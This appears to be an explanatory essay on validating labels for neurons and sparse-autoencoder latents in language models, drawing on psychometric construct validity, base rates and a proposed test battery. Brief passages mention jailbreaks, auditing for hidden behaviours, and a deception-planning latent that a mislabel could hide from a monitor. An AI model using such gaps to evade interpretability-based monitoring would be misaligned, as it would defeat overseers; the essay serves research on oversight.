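Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied neurons from the output side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what neurons add to the residual stream, using a method called the J-lens. The J-lens estimates how a small change at an intermediate layer would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. Applied to a neuron's output weights, it lists tokens that the neuron makes more likely.

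Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure depends on how well the J-lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average. Noise could make a clean neuron look mixed, so the true share of mixed neurons could be even lower. But because the J-lens describes outputs as tokens, it may also miss a second effect that no single word expresses.

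A label that covers only what makes a neuron fire can miss the neuron's effect on the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the output "John", but an automatically written description of when it fires doesn't include the name.

This neuron has one simple function when judged by its output, although its inputs make it look polysemantic because password cracking and the Gospels have no obvious connection. Its firings make sense once we know which word comes next, just as "boat" explained some of the *Titanic* neuron's firings. A labeller who looks for a theme in the preceding text may well miss this.

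The "John" neuron therefore supports the view that neurons are simpler than they look, but it counts against labels that describe only when a neuron fires. It has a single function if that function is to produce the word "John", but two if its function is to recall a fact, because the tool and the evangelist are different things with the same name.

The activation's sign also matters. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it produces "John" by subtracting w. Someone who looked only at the passages with the highest activations would see passages where the gate is closed.

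*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading their strongest passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens tokens together. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search by keywords or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Because the selection combined evidence about inputs and outputs, we can't tell how well neurons chosen from their strongest passages alone would have done.

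### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them are dense, meaning they have no separate experts. For each model, it measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%.

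In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed many more of them.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
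| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A higher number of neurons makes a prediction harder to explain, though it doesn't make any single neuron harder to label. Even if every label were correct, nobody could read 286,000 of them for one token. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they asked a narrower question, which form of a verb the model prefers, and held every other neuron at its average activation. Keeping all of a model's predictions almost intact is a much stricter requirement.

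The figure for Goodfire's own model also makes it look somewhat sparser than it is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router selects, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%. inneratom-ai puts the share at about 18% when the shared expert is included. When the study ranked all the neurons together instead, 12% were enough to keep the loss within the same limit. The model is still sparse by either count, and sparser than the largest Gemma 3.

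A more serious objection for labels is that an expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends them, so their top examples may look alike because the router has already sorted the text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for finding clusters of similar points, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those two models therefore comes from the sorting. The study has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The objection also doesn't affect Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

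None of these measurements tests the 90% estimate, because sparsity is about how many neurons a model needs, not what they do. A labelling study by inneratom-ai is meant to test the estimate. Its result will depend on the same decisions about thresholds and breadth that Cammarata describes, so it would be most useful if independent raters applied a rule fixed in advance.

### Jailbreaks, gibberish and other unusual text

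A label that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that matter most for safety. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents its conclusions rest on. The post proposes tests on several other kinds of text:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- random words strung together;
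- "glitch" tokens, which make a model behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training;
- jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

BERT's neuron 221 showed that a clear pattern in one collection of text can disappear in another. This is probably less of a risk for Qwen's neurons, because they lie on a privileged basis and Tigges and colleagues traced their causes and effects. Their corpus of 10 billion tokens is also far larger than the four collections used for BERT. But a large corpus can still lack variety, and new jailbreaks are unlike most existing text.

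The post also suggests that such tests should check whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. A neuron labelled "requests for weapons" adds little if it fires only on prompts that plainly ask for weapons, but it would be more useful if it also fired on a disguised request that a reader would miss.

The record-breaking texts don't resolve this objection, although some go beyond anything in the corpus. The model wrote them from the labels, so the search was for stronger examples of what each label already describes. If a neuron had a second function that appeared only in jailbreaks, this search would be unlikely to find it.

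## What the cases share, and the tests a label needs

In each of the nine cases so far, someone looked at a few extreme examples, guessed what they had in common, and named a factor or unit accordingly. The table follows one guess from each case.

| Case | Guess from the strongest examples | What became of it | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's school subjects | One general intelligence | The correlations held, but the single cause is still in dispute | Rotation, and Thomson's model of many small causes |
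| Ratings of supervisors | Factors such as "reliability" | Wrong | The ratings were random numbers |
| BERT's neuron 221 | Song titles | Wrong outside Quora | Other corpora |
| Image neuron 3b:379 | Curves | Right for strong firings, incomplete for weak ones | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |
| A neuron in GPT-2 | Days of the week | Partly wrong: silent on "Thursday" | New sentences written from the label |
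| A latent in Claude | Golden Gate Bridge | Right for strong firings, looser for weak ones | Ratings at every activation level |
| A latent in Gemma | Words that start with S | Silent on "short" | A word list made without the latent |
| A latent in Pythia | Country names in Supreme Court citations | A good label, but the latent did not come back | A second dictionary |
| A neuron in Llama | Two unrelated subjects | One effect, the word "John" | The neuron's effect on the output |

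The evidence in these cases came from weaker activations, inputs that didn't activate the unit, other text, other networks, or changes to the model. Reading more of the top examples didn't settle any of the cases. We can't estimate from the table how often labels fail, since researchers chose to write about many of these units because they were unusually clear or misleading.

### Four errors

A label can be wrong, as "song titles" was for neuron 221. Labels that are too broad are also wrong, such as "days of the week" for a neuron that doesn't fire on Thursdays. Other labels are right only for strong activations. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good name for what activates Claude's latent most strongly, but the label needs a stated activation level below which it no longer applies.

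Two other problems have little to do with the label's wording. The latent may be unstable and disappear when researchers retrain the dictionary. Or the model may not use the unit as the label suggests. For example, turning up Claude's "gender bias awareness" latent made the model's answers more biased.

These errors need different repairs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as splitting a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. If a hypothesis fails, researchers have to improve either the hypothesis or the split. A better label can correct "song titles", but relabeling can't fix a latent that vanished when the seed changed.

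### Construct validity

Psychologists had a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, because there is no perfect measure of anxiety to check a new test against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to defend a test's name without one. They used the word "construct" for the attribute that a test is assumed to reflect. To support the name, researchers work out what else should be true if the test measures that construct, and then check whether it is.

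Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone might conclude that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but a critic could accept the correlation and reply that the test measures academic ambition. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. In the example, the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how much worse people think under painful electric shocks (0.55). They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

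Cronbach and Meehl would ask the same of a label. If "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right label, the latent should fire on descriptions that never name the bridge and fire much less on the Brooklyn Bridge, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong. They also warned that anyone who summarises what a group of indicators has in common is "already making some guesses" about indicators nobody has tried yet.

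One of their examples closely resembles the problem of top examples. Psychologists had built a scale for "psychopathic deviate" from the answers of hospital patients with a particular diagnosis. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl challenged readers to write a short description that covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet clinicians who knew the scale could readily predict such results, so the scale evidently measured something. A unit whose top examples look unrelated may likewise have one function that isn't visible in the examples, as the "John" neuron does.

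Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not agree too closely with tests of something else. A test of social intelligence lacked discriminant evidence. On average, three of its subtests correlated at 0.28 with each other and at 0.36 with three subtests of general mental alertness, so there was no sign that "social intelligence" was a separate ability.

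The methods have to be independent because the method itself affects the scores. When schoolchildren rated one another, their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The 0.74 probably has more to do with how children rate classmates they like than with any link between the two virtues. Detection and fuzzing have the same weakness as evidence for a label, since both rely on a language model to apply the label. Agreement between them is better evidence of reliability than of validity. The curve detectors had much better convergent evidence, from photographs, drawings and the network's weights.

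Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a definition that is simpler but harder to satisfy. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Suppose a latent fires on words that end in "s". On most text, its firing would match the label "plural nouns" fairly well. Somebody using Cronbach and Meehl's method would discover the mistake once they tried "gas" or "children". On the causal definition, the label is invalid even if nobody tests those words, because the final letter causes the firing, whether or not the word is plural.

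This suggests changing one property of an input at a time, which is much easier with text than with people. The condition that the attribute exists is harder to apply. Plural nouns exist in English, but a claim about a network also requires that the network have a variable for them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a similar standard from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which an explanation of a network must refer to real entities inside it, describe a causal chain and make testable predictions.

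### A proposed set of tests

We propose nine tests, roughly in order of the effort they take. We chose and ordered them ourselves, but most of their parts are not new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends several of these parts for interpretability methods in general, including using random directions as a baseline, training with more than one seed and reporting failures.

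1. Fix predictions in advance. Write down the label, what should follow from it, and which results would count against it. If the results lead to a new label, test that label on new data, as Cronbach and Meehl required after any reinterpretation.
2. Sample firings at random from every activation level. If level b contains a share w_b of all firings, and a share p_b of the sampled firings fit the label, the overall precision is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … over all levels. Report the levels separately too.
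3. Try near misses. Collect or write passages that just fit the label and passages that just fail to, without looking at the unit's activations. Then see where the unit fires.
4. Compare rival labels. Write at least two others that fit the top examples equally well, and test all of them on passages where they disagree.
5. Repeat the labelling with new samples of examples and a different labelling model.
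6. Use a second corpus, as different from the first as the claim requires.
7. Run controls. Apply the same procedure to random directions and to an untrained copy of the network.
8. For latents, retrain the dictionary with another seed and at another size, and look for a match.
9. Change the unit's activation. Turn it off on ordinary text as well as up, and compare the effects with those of equally large changes to other units.

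A label may also fit other units equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and they labelled 101 latents "plural nouns". On average, someone given a label would still have about seven latents to choose from. McCann proposes comparing each latent with the latents most similar to it. A language model is given the first latent's label and two passages, one on which only that latent fires and one on which only a similar latent fires, and has to pick the passage on which the first latent fires. If the label fits both latents equally well, the model will be right about half the time.

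This is discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The figures probably exaggerate how often labels collide, because the latents came from a study of subject-verb agreement, where plural nouns are bound to be common. A shared label isn't necessarily wrong. If a model represents plurals in 18 places, the label may be accurate for all 18 latents. It becomes a problem when someone writes that a model uses "the plural noun feature", as though there were only one.

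McCann also suggests an easier correction, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. This correction would be simple to defeat, because changing one label to "nouns in the plural" would multiply its score by about a hundred without making it more informative.

### Base rates

Near misses matter because most units fire so rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 1 passage in 10,000. A judge who knows only the label decides whether each passage should activate the unit, and is right for 95% of the passages on which it fires and 95% of those on which it doesn't. On a test with equal numbers of both, the label would score 95%. In a million ordinary passages, the results would be:

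| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge expects a firing | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Judge expects silence | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 passages that the judge flags are true firings. If we take the judge's decisions as what the label means, the label has a sensitivity of 95% but a precision of about 0.2%. It describes nearly everything that activates the unit, along with 49,995 passages that don't.

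Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, gives the general formula. Let P be the share of passages on which the unit fires, s the share of those that the judge gets right, and t the share of silent passages that the judge gets right. The share of flagged passages that are true firings is

Ps / (Ps + (1 − P)(1 − t))

Psychologists had this problem with tests for rare conditions. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. Always answering "silent" would be correct for 99.99% of all passages, compared with 95% for the judge. This standard is a little too strict for a label used only for search, because a flagged passage is still 19 times as likely as a random one to activate the unit.

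For the same reason, plain accuracy is a poor score for units that rarely fire. Oikarinen and Yan simulated a neuron that matched its concept perfectly, then removed half of the marks showing where the concept occurs. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the neuron fired on about half of all inputs, but barely changed when it fired on 1 in 10,000. The F1 score fell by a third in both cases.

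Testing more silent passages helps, but it takes a lot of them. A judge who makes no mistakes on 100 random silent passages could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, even if the judge caught every firing, only about 0.3% of the flagged passages would be real. To show that at least half of those passages are real, the judge would need to make no mistakes on about 30,000 silent passages.

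Near misses are a more efficient test because false alarms are likely among them. For example, suppose 1 passage in 1,000 is a near miss and the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of them. Those errors alone add 100 false alarms per million passages, as many as the feature's actual firings. Testing a hundred near misses would reveal the problem, whereas a hundred random passages would probably contain none. We still have to estimate how common near misses are in ordinary text, because if they are rare, a bad result on them could make a good label look useless.

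### Matching the tests to the claim

Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that we validate the inferences we draw from a test, not the test itself. Likewise, a label can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for different kinds of claim. It classes a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, even for a description of when a latent fires. The table gives our own recommendations for four common uses.

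| Test | Browsing | Finding a concept | Monitoring | Explaining a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions fixed in advance | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Firings from every level | helpful | yes | yes | yes |
| Near misses | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rival labels | no | yes | helpful | yes |
| Repeated labelling | no | yes | helpful | yes |
| Second corpus | no | yes | yes, from real use | yes |
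| Random and untrained controls | no | yes | no | yes |
| Retraining (latents only) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Changing the activation | no | helpful | no | yes |

Someone browsing a dictionary of features for ideas can use top examples alone. Cronbach and Meehl similarly allowed unvalidated tests to be used as a source of suggestions to confirm by other means.

A researcher who reports finding a concept, such as Arabic script, is claiming that the network represents it. The controls and retraining matter here because the claim is about the trained network, not one dictionary.

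A company that monitors conversations, by contrast, can keep using the same dictionary, so it doesn't matter whether another seed would produce a different one. But the company does need to know how many harmful requests the latent misses and how many false alarms it raises when such requests occur at their real rate. It should also compare the latent with a classifier trained on the same labelled examples, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend for prediction in general. If the classifier does better, the company has little reason to use the latent, however good its label is.

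Explaining a mechanism is the most demanding use, because even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example based on an argument by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. A network's activations are three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The difference comes entirely from the third number. The first number also differs between the inputs, but it doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs.

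A researcher proposes that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the relevant information. To test this, the researcher copies the activation along v from A to B. That activation is (2 × 1 + 0 × 1)/√2 = √2 for A and 0 for B, so B's activations become

(0, 0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0)

The output for B changes from 0 to 1, as predicted. But the third number, which normally determines the output, is still 0. The edit took information from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and put it into the second, which the network wasn't using. Testing the parts of v separately would have exposed this, because changing the first number alone doesn't change the output, and the second doesn't differ between the inputs.

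*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a warning from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after researchers permanently destroy the region, so the immediate disruption came partly from the shock to the rest of the system. The opposite can happen in language models, where later parts sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a unit may matter even though turning it off changes little.

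If a label is part of an explanation, we want to see an effect on the predicted words, little effect on other words, and signs that the effect takes the route the network normally uses. Barez and colleagues measure the second as specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If turning off a unit lowers performance by 8 points on the target and by 1 point on each of two other behaviours, its specificity is 8/10, or 0.8. The figure depends heavily on which other behaviours the researcher includes.

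### One latent from start to finish

A hypothetical latent shows how the tests work together. It fires on 1 passage in 10,000, usually at a unit of measurement. Its top twenty examples are all instructions for taking medicine, such as "take 200 mg twice daily", so a labeller calls it "drug doses".

The researcher writes down two alternatives to the label "drug doses": "units of measurement" and "amounts of a substance to take or add". If "drug doses" is right, the latent should not fire on recipes. The researcher then samples 40 firings from each of three activation levels.

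| Activation | Share of all firings | "Drug doses" fits | "Amounts to take or add" fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 6 | 5% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 2 to 6 | 25% | 34 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| below 2 | 70% | 14 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The precision of "drug doses" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.35, or 51%. For "amounts to take or add" it is 81%. Many of the weaker firings are on recipes. The researcher now prefers the broader label partly because of these passages, so that label has to be tested on a fresh sample. Its precision there is 77%, give or take 10 points.

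Next, a language model writes 50 passages of each of four kinds.

| Passages | "Drug doses" | "Units of measurement" | "Amounts to take or add" | Latent fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of medicine | fits | fits | fits | 46 |
| Ingredients in recipes | does not fit | fits | fits | 41 |
| Lengths and distances | does not fit | fits | does not fit | 2 |
| Medical advice without amounts | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit | 1 |

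Only "amounts to take or add" matches all four rows. The latent fired on 87 of the 100 passages that fit this label, but those passages were written to be clear examples. To measure sensitivity in ordinary text, the researcher searches a million random passages for numbers followed by a unit of weight or volume. The search returns 3,000 passages, and a language model classifies 110 of them as fitting the label. The latent fires on 72 of these, a sensitivity of 65%. Most of the passages it misses are about drinks, such as "pour 50 ml of gin", and a latent for cocktails fires on them instead. This looks like absorption, though the researcher would have to test the cocktail latent to be sure.

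Four of five new samples lead to much the same label, and the fifth leads to "cooking". In a second corpus, which contains laboratory instructions, the latent fires on amounts of chemicals, as expected. None of 100 random directions separates the four kinds of written passages as well as the latent does. A dictionary for an untrained copy of the model has latents for "mg" and "ml", but they fire in any context. These results support the claim that training produced something more than a detector for single words.

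A second dictionary of the same size has a latent that fires on 80% of the same passages. A dictionary four times as large has two instead, one for medicine and one for cooking. So the latent isn't specific to one random seed, but its breadth depends on the size of the dictionary.

Finally, the researcher sets the latent to zero on ordinary text. After "200 mg", the probability of words about timing, such as "daily", falls from 0.30 to 0.22. Setting other latents of similar strength to zero changes that probability by at most 0.01. In recipes, setting the original latent to zero changes hardly anything. The original label, "drug doses", therefore describes poorly when the latent fires but fairly well where it has a measurable effect.

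An accurate entry for this latent would be "amounts of a substance to take or add; precision about 77%, sensitivity about 65%, misses many drinks; helps predict timing after drug doses". This entry supports the claim that the model represents such amounts. It would not justify using the latent to monitor for dangerous advice about doses, because the latent misses about a third of what the label covers and nobody has measured how well it detects dangerous advice. As part of an explanation, the entry supports only a claim about the latent's effect on timing words, and how that effect reaches the output is still unknown.

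### Can anyone afford this for millions of latents?

Barez and colleagues admit that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies. People couldn't do it by hand, because if each latent needs 500 judgements of ten seconds each, a million latents would take one person about 160 years of non-stop reading.

For language models, the cost depends on the test. At 200 tokens per judgement, 500 judgements take 100,000 tokens per latent, or 100 billion tokens for a million latents. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, that is $10,000, less than many research projects spend on computing. McCann's comparison with neighbouring latents costs about 32 times as much as a detection score. Retraining and the untrained control are expensive, but researchers need to do them only once per dictionary.

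Most claims don't require testing every latent. To estimate how many labels in a dictionary are sound, a researcher can thoroughly test 300 latents drawn at random, which gives a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points. A claim about one latent requires testing that latent and its rivals. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) took this approach with a network trained on data from a particle detector. Most of its 1,024 latents matched none of the concepts tested, and further tests eliminated all but a few of the remaining candidates because their apparent matches had other explanations.

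If a researcher searches a dictionary of a million latents for one that matches a concept, about 50,000 will pass a 5% significance test by chance. The best match needs to be tested again on new data, however high it scored in the search.

The objection is stronger for latents that nobody selects. If a latent for planning a deception has the label "theatre", an auditor who searches the labels for "deception" will never find or test it. Testing the selected labels carefully can't solve this, so the auditor should also search without labels, by running the model on examples of deception and looking at every latent that fires unusually strongly.

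Cronbach and Meehl wanted the manual for each test to state the proposed interpretation, how well the evidence supports it, and what that evidence is. A public dictionary of latents could do the same with almost no effort by marking each label "top examples only" until someone has tested it further. Psychology's record suggests that advice alone is not enough. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.
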